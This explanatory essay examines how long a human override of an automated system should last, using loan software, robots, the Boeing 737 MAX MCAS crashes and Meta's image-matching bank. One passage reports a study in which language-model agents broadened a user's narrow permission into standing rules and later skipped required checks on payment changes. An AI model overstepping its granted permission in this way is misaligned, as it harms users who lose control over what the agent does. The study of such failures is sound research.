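# When a Human Override Should Change an Automated System, and When It Should Apply Only Once

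## What a human override can change, and for how long

A person overrides an automated system by stopping, reversing or replacing what it decided or was about to do. For example, a pilot overrides an aircraft's automatic trim by moving a switch, and a doctor overrides a drug warning by prescribing the drug anyway. An override has a one-off effect if it settles only the case at hand, and a lasting effect if it also changes how the system treats later cases. Designers have to choose between the two, often without knowing why the person stepped in.

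Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan to a 28-year-old woman with a master's degree and an income of $60,000, and a loan officer reads her file and approves the loan. The software's rule may be wrong. For example, the bank may have lowered its age threshold from 30 to 26 last month, while the software still follows the pattern of older decisions. The same rule will then affect the next 28-year-old applicant. Or the rule may be sound and this applicant an exception, meaning that the officer was right to decide against the rule in her case but the rule is still right for others. She might, for instance, have a parent who guarantees the debt, which the software cannot take into account. The officer may also have misread her income, and the refusal may have been correct. In all three cases, the bank's log shows only that the software refused the loan and the officer approved it.

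A correction is an override that also shows or states what the system should have done instead. The officer's approval is a correction. Freezing the application and passing it to a colleague would also override the refusal, but without showing what the right decision was. Even a clear correction does not specify its scope, which is the set of cases, users or situations it applies to. The approval might apply to this applicant, to everyone aged 27 to 30, or to every branch of the bank. Duration is how long an override lasts before the system returns to its earlier behaviour. An override might last for one transaction or until somebody deletes a rule.

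People seldom state the scope of an override. *CRAFT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated robots, gives the example of a robot that sets a glass of water beside a laptop, near the edge of a table. The person says, "Not there." This may mean that drinks should stay away from the laptop, or that they should stay away from the edge. If someone then moves the laptop to the middle of the table, the original spot is acceptable under the first rule but not the second.

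Drift is gradual change in a system's behaviour that nobody decided on, produced by many small updates. If the bank retrains its software every month on whatever its officers approved, a year of generous approvals can loosen the lending standard without anyone choosing to loosen it. Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, contrast conventional software, whose errors are often predictable and traceable, with learning systems, whose errors may emerge unpredictably as they process new data. It is therefore harder to trace a bad loan back to the overrides behind it when the software learns.

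### Terms for systems that learn

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a numerical score for the result, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. A person who interrupts the agent during training changes what happens to it, and can therefore change what it learns.

In machine learning, a policy is the function an agent uses to choose an action in each situation. In many current systems, a neural network computes the policy, which is stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

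The objective is what designers build or train a system to maximise or minimise. Researchers also call it a reward function, or a cost function when lower is better. An override can point to a fault in the policy or in the objective. If the loan software's objective is repaid loans and it refuses a reliable applicant because its data include few people like her, the policy is at fault. If the bank also wanted to serve first-time borrowers but nobody wrote that into the objective, the objective is at fault, and more training on it will keep producing the same refusals.

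An agent is corrigible if it does not resist when people correct it, change it or switch it off. This is separate from learning, since a simple thermostat accepts every change to its setting without learning anything, and an agent could learn a lot from past overrides and still act to prevent the next one. One question in the theory of corrigibility is whether learning from overrides weakens an agent's reason to obey.

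### Where an override can be kept

In the simplest arrangement, an override applies only to a single action. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of joint human and machine decision-making, formalises this kind of oversight as a function that takes the case, the machine's prediction and the human's expertise, and returns either "accept" or "reject". In the survey's example, a dermatologist agrees or disagrees with software that has classified an image of a skin lesion. The override affects only that patient and does not change the software, so there is nothing to undo, but the software will classify a similar image the same way tomorrow.

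An override can be a setting that lasts for a session or an event, as when the loan officer switches off automatic refusals for an afternoon. It affects every case handled in that time. It is easy to undo because it expires by itself or someone switches it back, but it may expire before the problem has ended.

The bank could make the override last longer by adding the applicant's customer number to a list of people the software must not refuse. The entry applies wherever the bank uses the list, and anyone with the right access can delete it. It does not affect the next 28-year-old applicant, whose number is not on the list.

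A bank can change a model's decisions without retraining it by placing a rule on top. *User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a loan case in which the age threshold drops from 30 to 26 after the bank has trained its model. Relabelling old data and retraining takes time, so the software stores the change as a rule beside the model. When a 28-year-old applies, the software raises the age it passes to the model to just above 30 and requests a new prediction. The model still uses the applicant's other details, so its prediction may still be a refusal. If a regulation doesn't allow that, the bank can apply the rule's outcome directly. The rule affects every applicant in the age band, and removing it restores the old behaviour at once because the model itself hasn't changed. Hospitals can place rules over medical models in a similar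 way.

Daly and colleagues regard such a rule as a patch that could move into the training process once training has caught up. Similarly, under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank's model that no longer performs as expected may warrant an overlay, an adjustment or redevelopment. The guidance is not binding and excludes generative AI.

Agents built on language models, which use software tools to carry out tasks, can also save an override to their own memory, often a file of notes that they read in later sessions. Such a note usually concerns one user or project, but it can affect any task for that user or project. A user who knows the note exists can easily delete it.

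Some systems estimate their objective as a set of probabilities over what people might want, and an override shifts those probabilities. Zhang and colleagues' robot starts with about 1,800 candidate rules for each site. After every verdict, the software multiplies the weight of each rule consistent with it by 0.95 and of each inconsistent rule by 0.05, then rescales the weights to sum to one. A single mistaken verdict therefore cannot eliminate the true rule. But one "Not there" also shifts decisions about objects and places that the person never mentioned, and there is no single line to delete afterwards. To undo the verdict, an engineer would have to recompute the estimate from the full history without it, or the robot would need new verdicts that point the other way.

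An override is usually hardest to remove once it has been trained into the model's weights. A company that retrains a shared model on users' corrections changes it for everyone who uses it, including people who would have disagreed with those corrections. Engineers can restore an earlier version, but they lose whatever else the model has learned since.

Training can also teach something that nobody intended. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026), a model wrongly left out elements equal to the limit in a counting task. The corrections came from an answer key, not a person, and every one amounted to telling the model to count the element equal to the limit as well. The model improved on those cases. But when the limit was absent from the list, where the old belief had given the right answer, the model increasingly counted the next larger value instead in all four runs. The evidence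 for such replacement rules was weaker or missing for the other beliefs in the study, so they are a risk of one-sided corrections, not a regular result.

### Repeating an error or spreading it

If every override applies only once, the fault remains and people have to override it again. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) gives some idea of how much retaining a lesson helps. In the study, software agents repaired tasks they had failed. When the lesson was stored, 76.9% of the repairs still held the second time the agents encountered the task, compared with 52.4% for agents that simply tried again. The lessons came from the agents themselves and the test repeated the same tasks, so it barely examined how widely a lesson should apply.

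In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), simulated users told language-model agents to stop asking for confirmation during small coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. Each user overrode the agent's decision to pause on a chore in which little could go wrong. Depending on the model, between 69% and 94% of the notes the agents then wrote stated a standing rule. On a five-level scale of permission, 93.0% of 599 notes granted broader permission than the user's instruction.

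Liang and colleagues then loaded the notes into new sessions with high stakes, including changes to payments. Two Claude models from the AI company Anthropic, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, acted without the necessary check in 35% to 81% of episodes, compared with a baseline below 1%. Keeping the user's exact words helped, but raw transcripts of the same chores still produced rates of 10% to 60%, so an agent can read too much into even an accurate record. The scenarios were simulations designed to bring out harmful effects, so the percentages don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. They are better evidence that an agent can apply a note more broadly than its wording supports.

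A test of a stored correction should include cases where the correction ought not to apply. In *OopsieRecover* (2026), a robot's software learned from a single episode to keep clear of a steam handle, and the stored program prevented the collision in all ten new scenes. However, the experimenters steered the robot towards the handle every time, so the trial did not test whether the program would also block harmless movements. The test set in *TellOnce* (2026), a system for coding agents, includes both kinds of case. Of its 192 instructions, 120 should persist, 48 apply to one task only, and 24 are unclear about when they apply.

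Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid both kinds of error. Their software relies on memory when the robot has already received a verdict on the same action in a nearly identical scene. Otherwise, it combines memory with broader rules, giving more weight to whichever has better predicted earlier verdicts. Across 150 simulated sites, the robot took 12.4 wrong actions per 100 jobs in new scenes, compared with 15.1 under a method that only remembered corrections. In a setting where scenes often recurred, the figures were 6.9 and 9.4. The advantage is moderate, and the people giving the verdicts were also simulated.

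The combined method also depended on the requirement staying the same. When the requirement changed without announcement and old scenes came back, the method scored 0.298, slightly below plain memory's 0.317, because it kept applying verdicts from before the change. On this scale, an acceptable action earns one point and a wrong one loses one. Even a correction with the right scope can remain in force after the reason for it no longer holds. A single expiry date also doesn't suit everything that a system has stored. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) points out that a new tool can invalidate a robot's estimate of how parts respond to it, while the order in which the parts go together stays valid.

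### How much evidence an override gives

Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a bank's software has the wrong rule for a given kind of applicant. If the rule is wrong, officers override 80% of its refusals. If it is right, they still override 5%, either by mistake or because the applicant is an exception.

In a hypothetical example, officers review 1,000 refusals, each for a different kind of applicant. The rule is wrong for 100 kinds, and officers override 80 of those refusals. It is right for the other 900, and officers override 45 of those. Of the 125 overrides, 80 are for kinds the rule gets wrong, so a single override raises the chance that the rule is wrong for that kind of applicant from 10% to 64%.

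If a second officer, who has not seen the first decision, handles another applicant of the same kind, then on average 64 of the 80 kinds with a faulty rule will receive a second override, as will 2.25 of the 45 with a sound rule. After a second override, the chance that the rule is wrong is therefore 64 divided by 66.25, or about 97%.

Whether the software should change also depends on the stakes. Suppose repairing a faulty rule gains one unit of value and changing a sound rule loses four. If *p* is the probability that the rule is faulty, the expected value of a change is *p* − 4(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 80%. The expected value is −0.80 after one override and about +0.83 after two, so the software should change only after a second independent override.

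The number of overrides needed depends on these assumptions. If a wrong change did no more harm than a right change did good, the bank could change the rule once the chance of a fault passed 50%, and one override would be enough. If the bank had tested the rule so well that the initial chance of a fault was 1%, two independent overrides would raise it only to 72%, and the bank would have to wait for a third. Refusals that officers leave standing are also evidence. In the original example, one override and one refusal left standing by an independent officer give a 27% chance of a fault, so a bank that logs only overrides will overestimate how likely its rules are to be faulty.

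The 97% figure assumes that the two officers judge independently. Suppose instead that on one shift in twenty the officer is so tired that he approves everybody, and that on all other shifts he never reverses a sound refusal. When alert, he overrides about 79% of faulty refusals, so across all shifts he still overrides 80% of faulty refusals and 5% of sound ones. One override from him still gives a 64% chance that the refusal was faulty.

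A second override by the same officer on the same shift slightly lowers the chance that the rule is wrong. Among the 900 kinds of applicant for which the rule is right, the 45 that receive a first override because the officer is tired all receive a second one too. Among the 100 for which it is wrong, about 64 receive both. The chance that the rule is wrong is then 64 out of 109, or 59%. This is a little lower than after one override because a tired officer also produces runs of approvals. If he overrode ten refusals out of ten on that shift, the chance would fall to 24%.

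Overrides can also share errors for reasons other than tiredness. Ten officers who have read the same mistaken memo, or who can see a colleague's decision before making their own, may provide little more evidence than one. A bank can reduce this problem by sending the next case to someone who does not know about the first, and by asking officers for their reasons. A reason such as "her father guarantees the loan" shows that the case is an exception, which an approval alone would not show.

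The bank can also compare decisions with what happened later, which the Federal Reserve guidance calls outcomes analysis. This works when an officer approves an application that the software refused, because the bank can see whether the borrower repays. Refusing an application that the software approved leaves no loan to observe, so the bank has no direct way to find out whether the software was right.

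## The Boeing 737 MAX: a pilot override that lasted five seconds

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX airliners, and all 346 people on board the two flights died. In both cases, a false sensor reading triggered the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control software that lowered the aircraft's nose. The pilots overrode it with a switch on the control wheel. Each override worked, but MCAS could lower the nose again five seconds after the pilot released the switch.

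### What MCAS was for

The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the forward fuselage. Each has a small vane that swivels to line up with the airflow.

Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves hinged panels on the tail called elevators. The horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, also pivots. Pilots trim the aircraft by setting the stabilizer at an angle that keeps the nose steady without anyone pulling or pushing. If the stabilizer is too far nose-down, the pilot has to pull constantly, and beyond a certain point the elevators can't compensate. A cockpit scale shows the stabilizer's position in units of one degree, from 0 (fully nose-down) to about 17. A single electric motor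 moves the stabilizer on commands from the software or from trim switches on the control wheels.

The MAX's engines are larger than the previous 737's and sit higher and further forward. According to a review by the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow near a stall and in some tight turns. Boeing added MCAS to correct this. It operated when pilots flew by hand with the flaps (wing panels used for take-off and landing) retracted. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, so the pilot had to pull harder to raise the nose further. The largest command therefore took about nine seconds. Once the angle fell, MCAS moved the stabilizer back.

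On earlier 737s, pulling the control column back overrides any nose-down trim by cutting it off. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling, so Boeing suspended this cut-off whenever MCAS was active, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian transport safety committee's final report on the Lion Air crash. Pilots who pulled back when MCAS lowered the nose therefore no longer stopped the trim.

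### How releasing the switch re-armed the system

In the original design, MCAS used only one of the two sensors on any given flight. If that sensor gives a constant, falsely high reading, MCAS moves the stabilizer nose-down once the flaps are up. The pilot holds the trim switch in the nose-up direction, which stops the command and moves the stabilizer back. Releasing the switch resets MCAS as though the high-angle event were over and starts a five-second wait. When the wait ends, the reading is still high, so MCAS issues a new nose-down command.

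The override therefore made the next command possible. If the pilot had never touched the switch, a constant false reading would have produced only one command, because nothing else would have reset the system. The FAA found that an electric trim input "of any duration" restarted the cycle.

Each new command also moved the stabilizer by a set amount, whatever its position. Suppose every command is 2.5 degrees and the pilot reverses only 1.5. A stabilizer that starts at 5 units will be at 2 units after three cycles, and the fourth command will move it to the end of the scale. KNKT traced the reset to an assumption that crews would use the switches to return the aircraft completely to neutral trim. A pilot who did so would start every cycle from the same position, but would still have to repeat the correction for as long as the false reading continued.

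### The last minutes of Lion Air Flight 610

The day before the accident, mechanics replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor with one that read about 21 degrees too high. About two minutes after take-off, when the crew first retracted the flaps, the software trimmed the nose down for about ten seconds, moving the stabilizer from 6.1 to 3.8 units. The captain trimmed the nose back up, and the crew temporarily extended the flaps again.

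After the pilots retracted the flaps a second time, MCAS kept pushing the nose down and they kept trimming it back up for about six and a half minutes, until the recording ended. KNKT counted at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. In one early cycle, MCAS ran for six seconds and moved the trim to 4.67 units. The captain held the trim switch nose-up for seven seconds and then for one more second, which brought the trim to 6.27 units. MCAS started again five seconds after he let go.

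The captain kept this up for more than five minutes, and his inputs usually brought the trim back above 5 units. Meanwhile, his stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, ran continuously, and the two pilots' instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. The first officer was reading out a checklist for unreliable airspeed and answering air traffic control. The captain then asked him to take over the controls.

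The first officer's inputs were shorter. The trim stood at 5.4 units when the first of these commands began:

| Seconds before the recording ended | Automatic nose-down trim | First officer's nose-up trim | Last trim position logged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 units |
| 39 | 3 seconds | 1 second, then 4 seconds | 3.4 units |
| 27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 units |
| 11 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 units |

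The force on the pilot's control column rose from 65 to 93 pounds as he tried to hold the nose up. By the end the aircraft was descending at more than 10,000 feet per minute, and another nose-down command had just begun.

KNKT's excerpts from the voice recording include no discussion of the trim when the first officer took over. Neither the flight manual nor the pilots' training had mentioned MCAS. Only the captain's long inputs had kept the aircraft near its proper trim. By then the pilots had reversed MCAS's trim changes more than two dozen times, always in the same direction, and the software responded to the next reversal exactly as it had to the first.

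### The cutout switches

The crew could also override MCAS with either of two cutout switches beside the thrust levers. Moving one to "cutout" disconnects the trim motor, which stops all electric trim until someone moves the switch back. This also disables the pilots' own trim switches, so the crew has to turn a wheel by hand to move the stabilizer.

A different crew had used these switches the evening before, on the same aircraft and with the same faulty sensor. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes how that captain noticed the automatic trimming and moved the switches to cutout. When he moved them back to normal, the problem returned almost immediately, so he moved them to cutout again and the crew flew on to Jakarta using the manual trim wheel. The switches stopped the problem, while repeated use of electric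 trim on the later flight did not. The two flights had different crews and conditions, so they are not a controlled comparison.

After landing, that crew reported several faults but did not mention the stick shaker or the cutout switches. The override had protected their flight, but the aircraft left the next morning with the same sensor and both switches back in their normal positions.

The FAA initially concluded from this earlier flight that an average crew with no prior knowledge of the fault could handle it using existing procedures. In a November 2018 emergency directive, it told crews who encountered the problem to move the switches to cutout and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

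The Ethiopian Airlines crash came four months later. According to the NTSB, which drew on the preliminary investigation, the left sensor read about 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain reversed part of the first nose-down command. A second command began five seconds after he stopped trimming. He reversed all of it, but the aircraft was still out of trim. Flight data indicate that the crew then moved the switches to cutout.

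This stopped MCAS but left the stabilizer too far nose-down, so the crew had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder logged two brief nose-up inputs from the electric trim switches, which suggests the cutout switches were back in the normal position. Five seconds after those inputs, MCAS trimmed nose-down again and the aircraft began to pitch down.

Pilots could reverse an MCAS command with the trim switches, but MCAS could then issue another. The cutout switches prevented further commands from moving the stabilizer by cutting off the trim motor, but they did not correct any mistrim that remained. The crew therefore had to trim the aircraft fully before cutting off the motor, or restore the trim afterward with the hand wheel.

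Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down trim as a runaway stabilizer and follow the procedure for it, which includes using the cutout switches. But Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the stabilizer's movement without the false sensor reading behind it, so the test pilots did not face the stick shaker and conflicting instruments. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect a crew's response.

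The pilots' overrides may also have disguised the fault, because trim that stops whenever the pilot presses a switch does not look continuous. The FAA later approved a revised checklist that also covers stabilizer movement "in a manner not appropriate for flight conditions".

### Why the system had a reset

A genuine high angle of attack can occur more than once in a flight, for example in a steep turn and later in a slow approach to a stall. If one press of the trim switch had disabled MCAS until landing, the column would have felt too light during the second event. Pilots also use trim routinely, so a single press is weak evidence of a fault. These are good reasons to let MCAS operate again, but they do not justify using the release of the switch as the signal, because the release, unlike a fall in the measured angle, does not indicate whether the high angle has ended.

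MCAS is much more dangerous if it wrongly reactivates than if it wrongly stays off. When it reactivates, it can move the stabilizer further than the elevators can counter. Without it, the pilot loses some of the required column feel in a manoeuvre that normal flights do not include, but can still lower the nose at a high angle of attack by pushing the column forward. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which made the redesign mandatory, states that the aircraft can continue its flight and land safely without MCAS.

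Some commenters on the proposed rule wanted Boeing to remove MCAS altogether, and others objected that it would be unavailable after a failure. The FAA told both groups that the aircraft needs MCAS to meet the handling rules when everything works, but that a function may be unavailable after a single failure if the aircraft can still fly and land safely. The FAA compared this to a twin-engine aircraft, which must be able to land safely on one engine.

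*Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, an unsigned document on the website of the US Senate's commerce committee, argues that the original design violated federal regulations, which require that pilots can readily counteract a probable malfunction and that its effects on the controls are minor. The document treats the failure of one angle-of-attack sensor as probable, and on that view the repeated commands violated the regulations whatever the crew did.

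### The redesign

In the new software, the trim switch no longer resets MCAS, and Boeing has removed the five-second wait. MCAS can activate once per high-angle event, and the measured angle has to fall well below the threshold before it can activate again. If the pilot trims during an event, MCAS pauses. It may resume if the angle is still high and rising, but only to complete the rest of the original command. MCAS cannot command more than 2.5 degrees in total during one event.

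The new software also preserves the pilot's adjustment. When the event ends, MCAS removes only the nose-down trim it has added since the pilot's last input, so the stabilizer returns to the position the pilot chose.

To limit repeated activations, the software also compares the stabilizer's current position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference grows so large that the pilot might soon be unable to control the nose with the column alone, the software disables MCAS for the rest of the flight. The reference position resets only after one continuous minute on autopilot or five continuous minutes of manual flight below the threshold.

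The software now also compares the two angle-of-attack sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, it disables MCAS and the related speed trim function for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for normal differences between the sensors. The gaps on the accident flights were about 21 and 59 degrees. If the software detects an electrical failure in one sensor, however, MCAS continues with the other. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and because MCAS could then issue only one command.

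A pilot's trim input doesn't change the threshold or the program in either version of MCAS, so overrides differ only in how long they last within one flight. The original software discarded the override after five seconds, while the cutout switches held it until someone moved them. In the new software, if the sensors disagree, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight without any action from the crew. The disagreement also creates a maintenance record, so engineers learn of the fault even if the pilots don't report it.

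## Facebook's image bank: successful appeals that did not correct the system

Facebook's software removes many images because they match ones that reviewers have already judged to break its rules. When a user appeals and a reviewer restores the post, the reviewer overrides the software. In a case from 2022, reviewers did this 210 times for the same political cartoon, but the software kept removing it. Unlike a pilot's correction on the 737 MAX, which could lapse after five seconds, each reviewer's correction was permanent, but it covered only one post.

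### How a matching bank works

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its image-matching system the Media Matching Service. When a reviewer judges that an image breaks a rule, software converts the image into a hash, a string of data that identifies it, and stores the hash in a bank. The software then compares the hashes of other images on the platform with those in the bank. When it finds a match, it takes the action Meta has chosen for that bank, such as deleting the post or covering it with a warning screen. Meta can check images as users upload them and scan existing posts.

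The Center for Democracy & Technology (2022), a digital rights organisation that submitted a comment on the cartoon case, thought that Meta probably used perceptual hashing. This method still matches an image that has been rotated or watermarked, but larger changes, such as text across the picture, usually prevent a match. The software compares only the images, so it cannot distinguish praise for an attack from reporting on it. This limitation matters little for child sexual abuse images, which are generally illegal in any context, but a great deal for a photograph of a massacre, which both a terrorist's supporters and a journalist might post.

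Each bank covers one policy or part of one. The cartoon was in a bank covering criminal organisations, under Meta's policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's content decisions, reported in its ruling *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) that two reviewers must agree before an image enters a bank under this policy. Meta told the Board that a human reviewer had added the cartoon by mistake. If the two-person check applied to the cartoon, a second reviewer made the same mistake.

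### The cartoon and its 215 appeals

In September 2020, during widespread protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted the cartoon as a comment on someone else's post. The cartoon imitated the crest of the National Police. It showed three uniformed figures holding batons over their heads and kicking a person who lay bleeding on the ground beside a book and a pencil. Its text included the words "Bolillo y Pata", which Meta translated as "Baton and Kick".

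In January 2022, 16 months later, the software matched the comment to the bank and removed it. A scan of older posts would explain the delay. The comment had three views and no reactions, and no user had reported it. The user appealed, but Meta upheld the removal under a different policy, on violence and incitement. Meta later accepted that both decisions were wrong.

The software had also removed other users' copies of the cartoon. Users appealed 215 of these removals, and reviewers granted 210 of the appeals (98%). The appeal that later reached the Board was one of the few that failed.

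Meta already had an alert for banked images with many successful appeals, and the alert was active for this bank. The cartoon triggered an alert to an engineering team around the time the software removed the comment. A month later, when the Oversight Board raised the case, Meta had still not reviewed the entry, and the image was still in the bank. The Board found it unclear whether the engineers had told the people responsible for reviewing such entries. Meta said some delay was normal but did not say when it would have dealt with the alert.

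Meta restored the comment only after the Board selected the case. It then reversed the remaining removals of the cartoon and the penalties on users' accounts. Meta did not let the Board publish the total number of removals, arguing that the figure would not accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems. The Board called the removals "extremely disproportionate" because their number was large even for a company of Meta's size.

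### One entry against 210 reversals

Adding the cartoon to the bank affected every matching copy for as long as the entry remained, but each successful appeal restored only one post. Someone whose copy the software removed after the 210th successful appeal would still have had to file their own, and the earlier appeals did not help users who never filed one.

Restoring only one post makes sense when that post is an exception, such as a news report that includes a terrorist group's video that is banned elsewhere. But reviewers reversed nearly every removal of the cartoon they examined, and those 210 posts were probably not separate exceptions. The cartoon itself broke no rule, and repeated reversals by different reviewers were much stronger evidence of this than a single reversal would have been.

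The reviewers may have leaned towards removal. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned that moderators could judge a post more harshly if they knew it matched banned material. If that happened here, the 98% success rate of appeals is even stronger evidence that the image did not belong in the bank.

The organisation proposed letting users appeal against an image's inclusion in the bank and letting moderators challenge entries they think are wrong. It also proposed requiring Meta to tell users when a match led to a removal. With these changes, any reviewer who restored the cartoon could have asked for a correction covering every copy, without waiting for an alert about the pattern.

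### What the Board could order and what it could only recommend

The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, which must also assess whether it can apply a ruling to identical content in a parallel context. The Board can recommend wider changes too, which Meta must respond to but need not adopt. In the cartoon case, Meta had already restored the comment, so the ruling required no further action. Any change to the banks depended on the Board's three recommendations.

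The Board asked Meta to reassess banked images when they attract many appeals and a high share of those appeals succeed. It also asked Meta to tell it what rates would trigger a review and to confirm publicly that every bank of prohibited content had such a mechanism. Meta agreed in part in *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*. It said it would introduce the reviews gradually because different teams run the banks. Some teams already had them, while others were still training their auditing systems.

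The Board also wanted Meta to set a limit on the time between flagging an entry for review and removing it if it proved wrong, and to provide a year of data on its progress. Meta again agreed in part, but said that each bank would probably keep its own limit because policies and uses differ. For some established banks, teams were already selecting entries with high appeal rates for possible review within 48 hours, a figure that doesn't include the time needed to complete the review.

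Meta declined the recommendation to publish the rate of mistaken entries for each content policy, arguing that such figures could confuse people because a later step in moderation may resolve an earlier error. This is a fair objection to using the error rate alone, since a removal that lasts an hour does less harm than one that lasts a month. But in the cartoon case the later steps failed too. Meta could have addressed this objection by publishing both the number of errors and how long corrections took.

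### Alerts, pauses and "ignore" banks

In the same response, Meta described several ways for appeals to affect a bank, including automated alerts that notify operations teams of unusual rises in appeals. The teams then review the entries and remove any that are wrong. Some teams were building a tool to distinguish reviewers' mistakes from technical faults, which matters because deleting an entry doesn't repair faulty matching software. The Center for Democracy & Technology noted that in early 2022 Meta reported restoring more than 413,000 items after a bug in its matching technology.

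An "appeals circuit breaker" goes further than an alert by pausing a cluster of matching content after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is reasonable. Reviewers can then re-examine the content and remove it from the bank if necessary. The pause does not depend on anyone reading a notification, the step that failed for the cartoon. Meta said in its response that it expected more teams to adopt the feature.

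Meta can also move a cleared image to an "ignore" bank, which prevents the software from removing it again. A decision to restore an image then applies to other copies of it, as a decision to ban it does. This carries a similar risk, because the software still compares only the images. If someone reposted the police cartoon with a call to attack a named officer, the caption could break the rules even though the drawing does not. An "ignore" entry should therefore prevent removals based on the image alone, without protecting the whole post.

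### How many successful appeals should pause an entry?

These numbers are illustrative, not Meta's actual thresholds. Suppose reviewers mistakenly grant 10% of appeals against a correctly banked image. If they judge each appeal independently, the chance that the first three all succeed is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. In a bank with a million correct entries that each attract three appeals, the software would wrongly pause about 1,000.

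The table compares this rule with three others, assuming that every image receives as many appeals as each rule requires. The last column uses the cartoon's actual appeal success rate of 210 in 215.

| Rule for pausing an entry | Correct entries paused, per million | Chance of pausing an entry like the cartoon |
|---|---|---|
| 3 successes in 3 appeals | 1,000 | 93% |
| 5 successes in 5 appeals | 10 | 89% |
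| At least 3 successes in 10 appeals | About 70,000 | Over 99.9% |
| At least 8 successes in 10 appeals | Fewer than 1 | 99.9% |

Counting only successful appeals works badly, because an image that attracts enough appeals will eventually have three granted by mistake. This is a good reason for Meta's circuit breaker to use the success rate as well. Requiring eight successes in ten appeals gives the best results in the table, but it takes longer. If one removal in fifty leads to an appeal, the software will remove about 500 copies before the tenth appeal, compared with 150 before the third.

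A low threshold is easier to justify for a pause than for permanent removal from the bank, because a reviewer can end a mistaken pause. But leaving a child abuse image online for a day is much worse than wrongly removing a cartoon for a day. A bank of child abuse images could keep sending matches to human reviewers during a pause instead of leaving them online unchecked. Differences like this support Meta's view that each bank needs its own standards.

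Organised groups could try to exploit the threshold. Suppose supporters of a violent group file 100 appeals against a correctly banked recruitment image, and reviewers again wrongly grant 10% of them on average. A rule that only required three successes would have a 99.8% chance of pausing the entry. But only about ten of the 100 appeals would succeed, far short of a required ratio of eight in ten.

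The group might do better by posting the image where Meta's rules allow it, such as with captions that condemn the organisation. Reviewers would correctly restore those posts, but the software would count each restoration as evidence against the entry. The one-in-a-thousand figure would also be too low if most reviewers failed to recognise a new group's logo and so made the same mistake.

A human review before permanent removal is therefore worth the effort if the reviewer considers how people use the image in general, not only in the successful appeals. Keeping the exact threshold from the public also makes it harder to exploit. The Board's recommendation allowed for this, since it asked Meta to disclose the triggering rates to the Board, not to publish them.

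### What Meta has reported since 2025

By June 2025 the Oversight Board was treating the new alerts as a model for other parts of Meta's moderation. Its *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations* (2025) concerned symbols that hate groups use but that also have other meanings, such as the kolovrat, a type of swastika used by neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans. The Board worried that Meta was removing too many harmless posts with these symbols and found that the company's enforcement data were not detailed enough. It recommended a system to flag surges in wrongful removals, like the one Meta had created after the cartoon case.

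Meta answered in August in *Symbols Adopted By Dangerous Organizations* (2025). It said its improved system detects when a banked image increasingly matches posts that do not break the rules, and that teams then re-examine the entry. The system covers all banks under the dangerous organisations policy, including the symbols in them. The police cartoon had been in one of these banks.

In its report on the second half of 2025, Meta said that its software temporarily pauses enforcement against a banked image that produces a high volume of matches, so that reviewers can check the image. If they find that it breaks no rule, they remove it from the bank. If they do not finish within a target time, Meta suspends enforcement against the image permanently.

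Under the new procedure, the removals stop if the review is late, whereas in 2022 the software kept removing copies of the cartoon while the alert went unanswered. In this description, however, the number of matches triggers the procedure, not the number of successful appeals. A wrongly banked image that few people post might never get enough matches, so taking it out of the bank would still depend on appeals or on a reviewer noticing the mistake.

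A match-based trigger can also be abused in a different way. Supporters of a violent group could upload a banned image many times to force a pause, and if they did this with enough images at once, reviewers might miss the deadline. The system Meta described in August would limit this risk if it can reliably tell which matching posts are harmless. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the safeguards work, because Meta gave the full procedure to the Board confidentially.

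Meta's public records also conflict on whether the work is finished. The report on late 2025 marks the recommendation on time limits as complete, while Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, a status table updated in June 2026, still lists it as in progress. The table marks the recommendation on reassessing entries as complete, but Meta had agreed to only part of it and defines "complete" to include partial implementation. Meta has not reversed its refusal to publish error rates.

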